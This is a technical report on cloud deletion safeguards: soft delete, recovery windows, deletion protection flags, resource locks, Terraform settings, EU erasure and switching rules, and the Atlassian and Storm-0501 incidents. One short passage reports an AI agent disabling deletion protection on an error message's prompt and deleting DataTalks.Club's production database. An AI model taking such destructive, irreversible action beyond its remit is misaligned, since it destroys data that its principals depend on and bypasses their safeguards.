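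Microsoft's *Manage and restore soft-deleted blobs* specifies that nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted blob before its recovery window ends. Snapshots and versions have weaker protection. *Permanent Delete of Soft deleted Snapshot and Versions without disabling Soft Delete* (Deeksha_S_A, 2024) explains that callers can purge them early without turning soft delete off. Microsoft added an optional setting to the delete call for this purpose, and its only allowed value is "permanent". Since Azure stores overwritten contents as snapshots, an overwritten file may be easier to destroy than a deleted one.

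A program can also purge a soft-deleted blob by accident. Azure has several types of blob, including one for ordinary files and another for virtual disks. If a program writes a new blob under the name of a soft-deleted one, Azure keeps the old data if the types match, but otherwise permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data under that name.

| | Google Cloud Storage | AWS Recycle Bin | Azure Blob Storage |
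|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Files and buckets | Disks, snapshots and machine images | Blobs, and containers through a separate feature |
| Default | On, 7 days | Off until the customer creates a rule | Container feature on, 7 days, for accounts created in the dashboard |
| Range | 7–90 days | 1–7 days for disks; 1–365 days for the rest | 1–365 days for blobs |
| Keeps overwritten data | Yes | No | Usually |
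| Early purge | No | No | For snapshots and versions |

Google's default probably protects the most customers, because the AWS bin protects only those who know about it and set it up. The AWS bin restricts early purges, but a week may be too short for a rarely used disk.

### When the name is taken

Azure can restore a soft-deleted container only under its original name, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*. If someone has given that name to a new container, Azure can't restore the old one, even if it has kept all the files. Microsoft's *Delete and restore a blob container with .NET* lists a minimum wait of 30 seconds before anyone can reuse a deleted container's name.

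Software can easily reuse a deleted container's name before anyone notices the deletion. Many applications create their storage container at startup if it doesn't exist, and Terraform can recreate it the next time an engineer applies the configuration. If someone deletes a container at 14:00 and the application restarts at 14:05, the application may create an empty container and start saving files to it. The service then works again, but the new container blocks recovery of the old data.

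Google Cloud has the same problem with buckets, but it allows the restore once an engineer has moved any files out of the new bucket and deleted it.

Cosmos DB, an Azure database service, has a soft delete feature that was still in preview in mid-2026. It reserves a deleted database's name for as long as the database is retained, so no replacement can take the name and block a restore. But a team that wants to start again with an empty database can't reuse the name until the recovery window ends or an authorized user purges the old database, which an engineer under pressure to end an outage might well choose to do.

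In these cases the deleted data only partly meets the definition of soft delete. The provider has hidden and kept the data, but whether anyone can restore it depends on what has happened to its name.

### Missing permissions and settings

A restored resource may also lack the permissions or settings that made it useful. The Azure key vaults described earlier come back without their role assignments. In Google Cloud Storage, a customer can give people access to files through a "managed folder", which has its own permissions. If someone deletes both the files and the folder, soft delete can restore the files but not the folder's permissions. According to Google Cloud, the customer may have to recreate those permissions before anyone who relied on them can restore the files.

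Restoring a snapshot from the AWS Recycle Bin brings back only some of its settings. AWS stops sharing a shared snapshot when it enters the bin, and a restore brings back all the earlier sharing permissions. But AWS Backup no longer manages its own snapshots once they have been restored from the bin, so someone has to delete them manually. A feature that makes it faster to create disks from a snapshot may also stay off until someone turns it back on.

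A machine image can't work without its snapshots, so the customer has to restore those first. If the rules keep deleted images for 30 days but snapshots for only 7, the image will remain in the bin for about three weeks after it becomes unrecoverable. AWS advises customers to keep snapshots at least as long as images.

A soft-deleted file's link to its original location can also break. Some Azure storage accounts arrange blobs in real directories, and Microsoft warns that renaming a directory disconnects the soft-deleted blobs in it. To restore them, an engineer has to change the directory's name back or create another directory with the original name.

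Cosmos DB avoids most of these problems by leaving the data in place. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* explains that restoring a resource only changes its status back to active. It returns with the same address, data and settings, and applications can continue using it.

### Overwritten database rows

Soft delete at the level of a database or its disk doesn't protect against mistaken edits, because it keeps only what someone has deleted. Suppose an engineer means to change one customer's address but leaves out the condition that selects the customer, so the database gives every customer the same address. The old addresses are lost, and deleting and restoring the database would only bring back the wrong ones.

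File stores can handle overwriting better than databases because a program usually replaces a whole file, and the service can keep the old one, while databases change small parts of a disk many times a second. Azure, for example, saves the old contents when a program replaces a whole blob. But Microsoft says that data a virtual machine has overwritten on an older "unmanaged" disk is unrecoverable, because the machine writes to the disk in small pieces called pages.

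Azure's soft delete has other gaps, even for whole files. Overwriting a blob in the archive tier, Azure's cheapest storage for rarely used data, permanently deletes the original. Soft delete also doesn't save overwritten blobs in accounts with real directories, or keep the old values when someone changes a blob's properties.

The engineer who overwrote the addresses needs a backup or snapshot from before the mistake, or a database that records its own earlier states.

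### Restoring into a shared folder

Restoring a folder can cause new damage if colleagues have carried on working. Suppose that on Monday someone deletes a shared folder containing budget.xlsx. On Wednesday a colleague who can't find the file makes a new budget.xlsx in the same place and spends the day on it. On Thursday someone notices that the folder was deleted by mistake and restores it.

In Google Cloud Storage, the restored file replaces the colleague's new one. The service soft-deletes the new file, so with the default window the colleague has seven days from Thursday to restore it. The colleague may not notice the change, since a file with the right name is still there. Restoring the new file replaces the old one again, so anyone who wants both has to copy one to a different name.

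In Azure accounts with real directories, restoring a deleted item fails if a live file or directory already has its name. Someone must rename or delete the live one first. This is slower when hundreds of files conflict, but it prevents the restore from overwriting live work.

Restoring everything deleted between two times can also bring back files that colleagues deleted on purpose, such as old drafts or a former customer's personal details. The provider can't distinguish these from the mistaken deletions, so someone has to go through the restored files and delete the unwanted ones again.

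## How long deleted data should be kept

A recovery window saves data only if someone notices the mistake and finishes undoing it before the window closes. This requires N + A < W, where N is the time to notice the mistake, A is the time to undo it and W is the length of the window.

The time it takes to notice a deletion includes nights, weekends and any delay caused by an error message going to the wrong inbox. If a script deletes a folder at 18:00 on a Friday and the recovery window is two days, the provider purges the folder on Sunday evening, 15 hours before staff return.

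The time needed to reverse a deletion varies even more. Cancelling the deletion of an AWS encryption key takes one API call, made at any point during a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Restoring a billion files in Google Cloud Storage would take about four days. The software company Atlassian needed up to 14 days to restore customer sites that a script had deleted in 2022.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the length of the recovery window affects the share of mistakes noticed in time. Suppose the time to notice a mistake follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five days. An unnoticed mistake then has about an 18% chance of being noticed each day, however long ago it happened. People notice a share of 1 − e^(−W/5) of mistakes within W days, which is about 33% for a two-day window, 75% for seven days and over 99% for 30 days.

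Those figures are for restores that take no time. If a restore takes a day, the share of mistakes that people can reverse falls to 18% with a two-day window and 70% with a seven-day window, but hardly changes with a 30-day window. If it takes four days, as with the billion files, people can reverse less than half of mistakes with a seven-day window.

Under these assumptions, each additional 11.5 days cuts the number of missed mistakes to a tenth. A 23-day window would be long enough to catch 99% of mistakes, so there would be little reason to consider a longer one.

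### Slow deletions

Many real data losses happen gradually. Google contrasts a sudden loss, in which a database goes from a million rows to ten within a minute, with a creeping one, in which ten rows disappear every minute for weeks.

Suppose a bug deletes 14,400 rows a day for six weeks before anyone notices. Each row's recovery window starts when that row is deleted, so with a seven-day window, engineers can restore only the last week's rows, a sixth of the 604,800 deleted. With a 30-day window, they can restore 71%. Even after they stop the bug, the oldest restorable rows keep expiring at 14,400 a day while they work out what happened.

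People take longer to notice gradual data loss than an emptied database. Google warns that a gradual loss may take days to attract the right person's attention, and some of its hardest recoveries involved bugs discovered weeks or months after release.

The illustration changes a good deal if a few mistakes take much longer to notice. Suppose nine in ten still take five days to notice on average, but the remaining tenth take an average of 60. A 30-day window is then too short for about 6% of mistakes, roughly 25 times as many as before.

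Finding mistakes sooner can help more than keeping deleted data longer. Gmail runs programs called validators, mostly once a day, to check its stored data for inconsistencies. Its developers rely on them to detect, within 24 hours, bugs that introduce inconsistencies. The checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing resources. The largest one covers so much data that Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and checks one part a day. A fault in that data could go undetected for up to two weeks, which is longer than many recovery windows.

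Validators also can't detect every mistake. Google Drive's validator checks that file contents match the listings in their folders. A deletion that removes both a file and its listing creates no mismatch, so it would presumably pass.

### What a longer window costs

The amount of deleted data in storage equals the volume deleted each day multiplied by the length of the recovery window in days. Suppose a company has 100 TB of live data and deletes 1 TB a day. With a seven-day window, the deleted data levels off at 7 TB, because the provider then purges 1 TB a day, as much as the company deletes. With a 30-day window, it levels off at 30 TB, so the company stores 30% more than it would without soft delete.

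This formula doesn't include the size of the live store. A company with only 10 TB of live data that also deletes 1 TB a day would keep the same 30 TB of deleted data, three times the size of its live store.

Recovery windows add the most storage, relative to live data, when files are temporary. Suppose a program writes 1 TB of working files a day, spread evenly, and deletes each file after an hour. Only about 42 GB is live at any moment, but a seven-day window keeps 7 TB of deleted files, 168 times as much. In general, the ratio of deleted to live data is the window divided by the lifetime of a file. Frequent overwriting has the same effect on services that keep overwritten data. A program that overwrites a 1 GB file every hour adds 24 GB a day to the deleted data, though the live file stays at 1 GB.

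The table combines the cost with both versions of the illustration, assuming that a restore takes no time.

| Window | Mistakes noticed in time, all with a mean of 5 days | Mistakes noticed in time, one in ten with a mean of 60 days | Deleted data kept, at 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33% | 30% | 2 TB |
| 7 days | 75% | 69% | 7 TB |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 94% | 30 TB |
| 60 days | Over 99.9% | 96% | 60 TB |
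| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 98% | 90 TB |

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common periods for keeping soft-deleted data. It doubts the value of keeping the data longer because most account hijackings and data integrity problems are reported or detected within 60 days.

Google says "the majority" without giving figures. A hijacking victim also has an obvious reason to complain, whereas the owner of a rarely used table may not look at it for months. The reasoning still holds for extra days, because the sixty-first day takes as much storage as the first and there are fewer mistakes left to recover from. In the less favorable version of the illustration, lengthening the window from 7 to 30 days makes about another quarter of mistakes recoverable and takes 23 TB more storage. Going from 60 to 90 days adds only between 1% and 2% and takes another 30 TB. Google relies on backups as its next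 layer of defense.

### Elephant's second-chance interval

The idea of a fixed period for undoing any change predates commercial cloud storage. In *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system*, Santry, Feeley and colleagues (1999) argued that file systems released a deleted file's space immediately because disk storage had once been scarce. By 1999 a single inexpensive disk was approaching 50 GB, and they thought some of that space should be used to protect users from their mistakes.

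Earlier protections depended on space or on the number of versions. A personal computer's trash can keeps files until someone empties it, so a file deleted just before then gets almost no protection. Cedar, a file system from Xerox PARC, kept a set number of versions of each file and deleted the oldest. A program that saved often could presumably make Cedar delete a good version within minutes.

Elephant's Keep Safe policy instead sets a time limit. Users can undo any change within a "second-chance interval", such as seven days, before it becomes permanent. Elephant keeps a complete history during the interval because nobody can reliably predict which action a user will regret.

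The interval starts when someone changes or deletes a file, however old the file is. If a user deletes a file last edited a year ago, Elephant keeps it for another seven days. A simpler rule that removed every version more than a week old would destroy the file immediately.

To limit the storage needed, Elephant lets users choose a different policy for each file. The Keep One policy stores no history and suits temporary files, browser caches and files that a program can regenerate. Of two other policies, one keeps every version and the other keeps only the important ones. Santry and colleagues estimated how much space this would save by recording activity on a server at HP Labs that about a dozen researchers used. During one working week, users and programs wrote an average of 112 MB a day, but 98.7% of it went to files that seemed to need no history, which left about 1.4 MB a day to protect.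 At these rates, a seven-day history of everything written would take up to 786 MB, while a history of only the protected files would take about 10 MB.

That is a very large saving, but it depends on sorting the files correctly. The researchers sorted them by rough rules based mainly on file type, and a misclassified file can't be recovered once it is deleted. They also ran two small trials, one with eight graduate students for about four weeks and one with a class of twenty for about two. The students did go back to old versions, but the trials were too short to test the long-term policies.

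### Self-securing storage

*Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) describes a recovery window designed to protect against an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account or the whole operating system. Elephant runs inside the operating system, so such an intruder could bypass it. The researchers therefore moved the history into the storage device itself, which keeps every old version and a log of every request for a guaranteed period, whatever commands it receives from ordinary users or a compromised computer.

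The period for which deleted data is kept has been called the "detection window" because it is meant to give administrators time to detect an intrusion. Changing its length or erasing part of the history requires separate administrative access, such as through a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key.

Strunk and colleagues estimated how many days of history would fit in 10 GB, a fifth of a 50 GB disk. In effect, they divided that space by the daily volume of writes in three earlier studies. File servers that received 143 MB a day could keep over 70 days of history. Servers on a busier Windows network, which received 1 GB a day each, could keep only 10 days. The researchers in the Elephant study, at about 110 MB a day, could keep over 90 days.

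Storing only the compressed differences between versions would extend these periods to a projected 50 to 470 days. The projection assumes a fivefold saving in space, based on a test with a week of daily copies of the team's own source code. Photographs or video would probably shrink much less.

Under Elephant's approach, 10 GB would last much longer, holding about 19 years of history if only 1.4 MB of each day's writes needed versioning. But self-securing storage allows no exemptions for temporary files, because an intruder could hide break-in tools in an exempt folder and then delete them without trace. An intruder could similarly exploit any rule that discards versions early. A company worried only about accidents can save a lot of money by exempting temporary data, but if it also fears a hostile caller, each exemption lets that caller permanently destroy the data it covers.

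An intruder can also fill a fixed amount of space with junk. The device could then discard the oldest versions, which would destroy the evidence; stop recording new ones, which would lose track of the intruder; or refuse further writes, which would lock out everyone else. Strunk and colleagues proposed slowing down the computer responsible so that a person has time to step in, though they did not yet know how well this would work in practice. A cloud provider can often add disks instead and charge the customer for the extra data.

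### Erasure duties and the EU Data Act

Users of self-securing storage can't permanently delete an embarrassing picture or an unsent draft until the recovery window ends, though they can hide it from everyone except the administrator. A long window can also create a legal problem when the data is personal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay". The organization normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. The GDPR does not set a deadline in days for purging the data, but an organization still holds any data its staff can restore.

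A requirement to erase personal data promptly can conflict with a recovery window that nobody can shorten. If a company deletes a former customer's file from Google Cloud Storage on 10 June, the file remains restorable until 17 June under the default seven-day window, or until 8 September under the 90-day maximum. Keeping personal data in a separate bucket with a short window would reduce the delay, but customer records are often the data a company most needs to be able to recover.

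Another EU law, the Data Act, sets a minimum period instead for customers who leave a cloud provider. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Under Article 25, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, cloud contracts must give these customers at least 30 calendar days to retrieve their data after the agreed transitional period ends.

The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the Data Act's timetable as a notice period of at most two months, a transition of normally at most 30 days, and then the retrieval period. If a customer gives two months' notice on 1 March 2027 and the transition takes 30 days, the transition ends on 31 May and the customer can retrieve data until at least 30 June. The Act also requires the provider to erase the data fully after the export.

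The 30 days help a customer who finds, after moving, that a table was never copied, but only if the customer notices before the data is erased. If only a quarterly report uses the table, the customer may not miss it until the old provider has erased it. The 30 days don't help someone who deletes a file by mistake during the contract, who has only the recovery window that the service offers.

The retrieval period covers most cloud services. Trial versions offered for a limited time are exempt from the whole chapter on switching, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 31 exempts services built mainly for one customer from some switching duties, including the ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027, but they must still offer the retrieval period required by Article 25.

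The EU may soon narrow these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes two exemptions in the Council's draft for contracts concluded by 12 September 2025. One covers services largely adapted to a customer's needs, and the other covers smaller providers. Neither would apply to infrastructure such as rented servers. The listed changes don't shorten the retrieval period, but customers with exempt contracts would presumably lose their legal right to the 30 days until those contracts expire.

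The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), two parliamentary committees had proposed deleting both exemptions, and European industry groups didn't expect the Parliament to adopt its own position before early 2027.

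## Deletion protection flags and who can remove them

A deletion protection flag blocks a deletion instead of delaying it, so the provider doesn't set aside a copy or start a recovery window. Once someone turns the flag off, the next delete request goes through without delay unless another safeguard applies.

Customers who rely on a deletion protection flag depend on everyone who can turn it off to leave it on. They also need to know which requests it blocks.

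### Flags that the provider enforces

AWS added deletion protection to its managed databases in September 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the flag is enforced in the dashboard, on the command line and in the API. It therefore blocks deletion by scripts too, unlike the dashboard's confirmation box, where users type "delete me". Switching the flag off takes one call to modify the database and causes no outage. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in the dashboard but leaves it off by default for those created through the API.

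The flag protects only the database as a whole. Anyone with the right permissions can still delete its rows or manual snapshots.

Azure's equivalent is the resource lock. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two kinds, one that blocks deletion but allows changes and one that blocks both. A lock on a resource group covers everything in the group, including resources added later. Locks apply to every user, so even an owner has to remove the lock before deleting anything.

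In Azure, removing a lock requires the Owner role, the User Access Administrator role or one of a few specialized roles. The widely used Contributor role lets people delete most resources but not locks. In AWS, the permission to modify a database covers both its deletion protection flag and routine changes such as adding storage, so an engineer who can make those changes can usually turn off the flag too.

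Azure locks apply only to requests that go through Azure's management layer. Programs normally delete files by contacting the storage service directly, so locks don't affect them. For example, if a storage account is locked, the management call to delete a shared folder fails, but the direct call still deletes it. Microsoft also warns that a read-only lock on a Cosmos DB container doesn't stop anyone from deleting the records in it. Locks also don't stop someone from canceling the Azure subscription, though Azure then deactivates the resources and waits before deleting them.

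Google Cloud has a deletion protection flag for Cloud SQL, its managed database service. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* lists several things the flag doesn't prevent, including deleting the database's backups or the project that contains the database. The flag also doesn't stop Google from suspending and then deleting a database because of billing problems. Anyone who can edit the database can switch the flag off without extra permission.

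Customers can protect the project itself with a lien, which blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* explains that removing a lien requires a specific permission, and that whoever places one can record the reason for it. A lien doesn't block the deletion of individual resources in the project, so a customer needs both a lien and the database's deletion protection flag to guard against requests to delete the project and requests to delete the database directly.

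### Flags that Terraform enforces

Terraform has its own setting, *prevent_destroy*. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy a resource with this setting. This is useful when an engineer changes a database's configuration without realizing that Terraform will have to replace the database.

Terraform's *prevent_destroy* setting is part of a resource's configuration block. Engineers usually delete a resource by removing that block, which also removes the protection, so Terraform destroys the resource. HashiCorp recommends using the setting sparingly because it makes some changes impossible to apply.

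Google's Terraform provider, the plugin that connects Terraform to Google Cloud, avoids this problem by checking the protection setting in Terraform's state. If an engineer removes the block, the deletion still fails. The engineer has to change the setting and apply the change before deleting the resource.

Chadha and Thornton (2024), in *Announcing Terraform Google Provider 6.0.0*, described default deletion protection for projects, folders and a few other resource types. In May 2026, version 7.33.0 added a "deletion policy" to almost all resources, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github hashicorp/terraform-provider-google v7.33.0*. Google Cloud's *Deletion policy* lists three values: "PREVENT" blocks deletion, "ABANDON" makes Terraform stop tracking the resource but leaves it running, and "DELETE" allows deletion. The default is usually "DELETE", so most resources are still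 unprotected unless an engineer changes the value.

None of these settings stops someone from deleting the resource from the dashboard or with a direct API call. Cloud SQL has two flags with similar names, one that works only in Terraform and one that Google enforces for every tool. A copy of the plugin's documentation published by OpenFabr recommends the second for full protection, but an engineer who sees "deletionProtection" set to true could easily assume that the database is already fully protected.

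In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from destruction "by any means". The answer was that only a policy in an external system could do that reliably, because Terraform has to let its users change their own configuration.

| Protection | Who enforces it | How someone removes it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS database flag | AWS | One call to modify the database | Deleting rows or manual snapshots |
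| Azure resource lock | Azure's management layer | An owner or access administrator deletes the lock | Direct requests to delete data; canceling the subscription |
| Cloud SQL flag | Google Cloud | Anyone who can edit the database switches it off | Deleting backups or the whole project |
| Google project lien | Google Cloud | Someone with permission to change liens deletes it | Deleting individual resources |
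| Google's Terraform settings | The Terraform plugin | Change the setting and apply it | Any deletion outside Terraform |
| *prevent_destroy* | Terraform | Edit the setting or remove the resource's block | Any deletion outside Terraform |

### What the extra step prevents

Microsoft's *Use resource locks to protect resources* argues that an additional step protects resources from actions administrators don't intend. This is most convincing for slips, such as when an engineer with both the test and live systems open types a delete command meant for the test system into the live one. A deletion protection flag makes the command fail instead of destroying the live database, and the error gives the engineer a reason to check.

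A deletion protection flag is much less effective when an engineer wrongly believes that a database is obsolete. An engineer who is convinced of this expects to have to remove the flag before deleting the database, and will do so.

The error returned when someone tries to delete a protected database is also a better warning if disposable databases are left unprotected. A University of Cambridge team, for example, turns off the Google plugin's default protection for tests. If an engineer on such a team tries to delete what they think is a test resource and finds it protected, that is good evidence that they have made a mistake.

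Some security tools encourage customers to protect everything. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS database instances do not have deletion protection enabled* describes a check that reports any unprotected database in Terraform files as a medium-severity problem, and AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes a similar check on running databases. These checks find important databases that somebody forgot to protect, but they can also make deletion-protection errors routine. If a team deliberately deletes 50 protected test databases a year and tries to delete one live database by mistake, it is right to override 50 of the 51 errors, and it may be switching the flag off out of habit by the time it tries to delete the live database.

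Deletion protection also relies on the caller stopping after the error, which the usual messages don't encourage. AWS's message ends with "please disable deletion protection and try again". The Terraform message shown in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* suggests either disabling *prevent_destroy* or leaving the resource out of the plan.

*How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced*, a question on HashiCorp's forum, describes a Terraform setup that tried to replace a Cloud SQL database every time the user applied a change. The deletion protection flag blocked each attempt and produced a message. The user didn't want to delete the database and asked how to get rid of the message. The message recommended setting the flag to false, which would have let Terraform destroy the database, and didn't explain why Terraform was trying to replace it.

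A simple script usually stops at an error like this, unless its author added a command to switch the flag off first. An AI agent whose identity has the permission can read the message and follow the suggestion in it within seconds. Agents already run Terraform against live systems, and one deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course community.

### Routine maintenance at the Ministry of Justice

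If engineers regularly switch off deletion protection for other reasons, it may already be off when someone later deletes the resource, so nobody has to make a separate decision to remove it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *RDS Snapshots*, a guide for teams on its cloud platform, describes one such reason. To restore an older snapshot to the same database, Terraform destroys the database and builds a new one from the snapshot. AWS would refuse to delete the database while protection is on, so staff have to switch it off first.

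Staff first take a manual snapshot of the current data. They merge a change that turns the flag off, then another that adds the older snapshot's name to the database's settings. After Terraform has rebuilt the database, they check the data and merge a final change to turn the flag back on. While the flag is off, AWS would also accept any other request to delete the database. If someone forgets the final change, the database works normally and there is no error to show that it is unprotected.

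The period just after the restore is especially risky. Removing the line with the snapshot's name, which looks like a leftover, makes Terraform destroy the restored database and create an empty one. The Ministry warns staff not to remove it as routine cleanup. If the flag is back on, AWS blocks the replacement and the data survives. An engineer who removes the line and turns the flag on in the same change would presumably still lose the database, because Terraform would start by destroying it while it is still unprotected.

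An old snapshot can also block the restore. Terraform saves a final snapshot before it destroys the database, always under the same name, so the deletion fails if a snapshot is left from an earlier restore. Staff then have to delete the old snapshot. The Ministry tells them to check it first, because it may be the only copy of the data from before the earlier replacement.

The Ministry tells teams to rehearse a restore on a test database before touching a live one. To retire a database for good, a team must switch the flag off with a separate command before removing the database from its Terraform files. The Ministry says it requires both steps so that deletion is deliberate, and here the flag works as its supporters want. During a restore, however, staff switch it off to keep the data, which leaves the database open to unrelated mistakes.

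AWS Managed Services, which runs systems for AWS customers, has a separate request type for changing the deletion protection flag. AWS's *RDS Database Stack* shows that the change doesn't start until someone submits that request. This makes it harder to switch the flag off as a side effect of other work, but it wouldn't stop someone who thinks the deletion is correct.

### Switching protection off as an alarm

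Security teams often treat the removal of a flag as a warning of deliberate deletion. Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes an alarm rule called *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* that searches AWS's log for successful requests to turn the flag off. Elastic rates the event as medium severity and advises investigators to find out who made the change, whether a migration or shutdown explains it, and whether backups have also disappeared.

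The rule ignores requests from Terraform and Pulumi, another infrastructure as code tool. This probably prevents many false alarms, since engineers often use these tools for planned changes. The alarm would go off when Ministry staff use the command line to switch the flag off and retire a database, but not when they switch it off through Terraform for a restore, or when a Terraform file contains a mistaken change.

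Even a correct alarm may come too late, because the rule searches roughly the last six minutes of the log, and a script can send the delete request a second after switching the flag off. The alarm is most useful if the caller pauses between the two requests, or if the deleted data has a recovery window that the caller can't shorten.

### Shortening a recovery window

A recovery window can fail the same way a flag does if the identity that deletes the data can also end the window. Google Cloud Storage and the AWS Recycle Bin don't allow this for data they already hold. Other services leave it partly to the customer to prevent this.

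AWS customers can add a condition to their policies that sets a minimum wait for deleting an encryption key. For example, a company could reject any deletion request with a wait of less than 30 days. Without such a condition, someone could cut a 30-day wait to AWS's seven-day minimum by canceling the deletion and scheduling it again. Anyone who can edit the policy can remove the condition, so a company may want to set it in a higher-level policy that the key's administrators don't control.

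In AWS Secrets Manager, the same permission covers ordinary deletion and the force option that skips the recovery window, although a customer can write a policy that blocks forced deletion. The force option is useful for test systems that a program deletes and recreates, because a secret pending deletion keeps its name and the program can't create the new secret until the old one is gone. Terraform users can set the recovery window to zero, which makes Terraform use the force option. If they copy that setting to a live system, its secrets also lose their recovery window.

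In Azure Key Vault, an identity with permission to both delete and purge keys can destroy a key immediately. Purge protection makes everyone, including the vault's owner and Microsoft, wait until the recovery window ends. Once a customer turns purge protection on, nobody can turn it off.

AWS Backup, which manages backups for many AWS services, stores them in vaults that can have a retention lock in one of two modes. In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions can remove the lock, so it stops ordinary users from deleting backups early but not a senior administrator or anyone who has taken over that administrator's account. In compliance mode, the lock becomes permanent after a cooling-off period of at least three days, and then neither the customer nor AWS can remove it. The customer can test and cancel the lock during the cooling-off period, so it doesn't protect against a hostile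 administrator until that period ends.

### Approval by a second person

Some services require a second person's approval instead of making a lock permanent. Azure Backup calls this multi-user authorization. A customer creates a Resource Guard, and a backup administrator needs temporary permission on it before doing anything critical, such as turning off soft delete for backups. Someone else, usually on the security team, owns the Resource Guard and decides whether to grant that permission.

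Requiring a second person's approval only works if the two people have separate powers. An administrator who controls both the backups and the Resource Guard can approve their own request. Azure customers can reduce this risk by putting the Resource Guard in a different subscription, or in a separate directory with its own administrators. Giving an AI agent its own identity without permission to remove protections follows the same principle.

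Requiring a second person's approval is a good defense against a slip or a stolen account, but it may not catch a misunderstanding that both people share. If both think the old database has been replaced, the second will approve its deletion. An approver who receives dozens of legitimate requests a week may also stop checking them carefully.

### An extortion attack on Azure

In August 2025, Microsoft described an extortion attack by a criminal group it calls Storm-0501. The group gained administrator rights over a large company's Azure systems, stole data, and deleted much of what remained, including backups.

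Resource locks and immutability policies, which are retention locks on stored files, made some of the deletions fail. The intruders then removed many of the locks and some of the policies and deleted the data these had protected, but they couldn't delete storage that remained under immutability policies. Azure lets an administrator remove an immutability policy until the customer locks it permanently, which probably explains why only some of the policies survived.

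The resource locks worked as designed, since Azure is meant to let an owner remove them. They delayed the intruders and probably left entries in the company's logs, but they couldn't protect data from someone with the owner's permissions. A retention lock that no administrator could remove gave much stronger protection.

Microsoft also pointed out that Key Vault's recovery window makes it harder for an intruder to hold data hostage by deleting a key. The window helps against an intruder with administrator rights only if the customer has enabled purge protection.

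This was one attack, and Microsoft didn't measure how often each safeguard works. But it is good evidence against counting a removable lock as protection from an intruder with administrator rights.

### Locks that nobody can lift

Permanent locks can make configuration mistakes permanent. Suppose an administrator means to keep 50 TB of backups for one year in a permanently locked vault but types 3,650 days instead of 365. At an assumed price of $0.05 per gigabyte a month, the company pays $2,500 a month for nine extra years, or about $270,000. If the administrator notices after the cooling-off period, neither a manager nor AWS support can correct the retention period.

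S3 has a similar permanent lock for individual files. According to AWS, the only way to delete a locked file early is to close the AWS account that contains it, which few companies would do to remove one bad backup if the account also runs live systems.

Even an ordinary lock can interfere with work that depends on deletion. Microsoft warns that locking the resource group Azure Backup creates for itself makes backups fail, because the service keeps at most 18 restore points there and can't remove the old ones. A lock on a group that contains a machine learning workspace stops Azure from removing idle servers, so the customer keeps paying for them. An administrator can remove these locks once someone finds the cause, but if backups fail for weeks before then, the company may not have a recent one when it needs it.

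A permanent lock can also conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure for much longer than an ordinary recovery window does. A company can plan for this by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and destroying that key when it has to erase the customer's data.

Deleting the key can also defeat the purpose of the lock. If someone does so by mistake and nobody notices during the waiting period, the vault will keep an unreadable backup for years. A company that locks its backups therefore also has to control who can delete the keys, for example by keeping them in a separate account that the backup administrators can't manage.

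## When staff and scripts deleted the wrong thing

The intruders in the Azure extortion attack had to remove locks before they could delete the data those locks protected. Atlassian, Google and Microsoft have each accidentally deleted live systems without meeting any such obstacle, although all three already had safeguards against mistaken deletion. In each case the company's own staff or software made the request, and the system treated it as valid.

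### Atlassian's wrong list

Atlassian sells Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for writing and sharing documents. Each customer has a "site", a container for its Atlassian products and their data. In 2021 Atlassian built the features of a separate app, Insight, into one of its Jira products. It then had to remove the old app from every site that still had it. Atlassian (2022) reviewed how this removal went wrong.

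One team requested the deletion and another ran it. The first team should have supplied the ID of each copy of the app, but it supplied the IDs of the sites instead. The API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whichever the ID identified, the app or the whole site, without warning the caller which it would delete.

Atlassian had checked the script beforehand. A colleague reviewed which API the script called and how, but not whether the IDs belonged to apps or sites. Engineers also ran the script in staging, a separate test environment, but the customers' IDs didn't exist there, so the test couldn't have exposed a wrong one.

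The engineers then tried the script on 30 real sites, and it removed the app from all 30 without affecting anything else. They had collected the IDs for this trial before the misunderstanding between the teams, so they were the correct app IDs. The trial therefore didn't check the list they would use next.

The script started on that list at 07:38 UTC on 5 April 2022. It went through the sites in order and finished at 08:01, by which time it had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, or about one site every 1.6 seconds. (Early reports put the number of customers at about 400, because Atlassian's first estimate left out many inactive, free and small accounts.)

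Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used the standard deletion workflow. A customer opened the first support ticket at 07:46, 15 minutes before the script finished. If the script deleted sites at a steady rate, about 300 were gone by then, and stopping it immediately could have saved nearly 600. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17 and connected the ticket to the script at 08:53, 75 minutes after the first site was deleted and 52 minutes after the last.

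### Recoverable and permanent modes

The script already had a form of soft delete. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* quotes Sri Viswanath, then Atlassian's chief technology officer, on the script's two modes. One marked an item for deletion but left it recoverable, and staff used it in their normal work. The other deleted the item permanently and was meant for data that compliance rules required Atlassian to remove.

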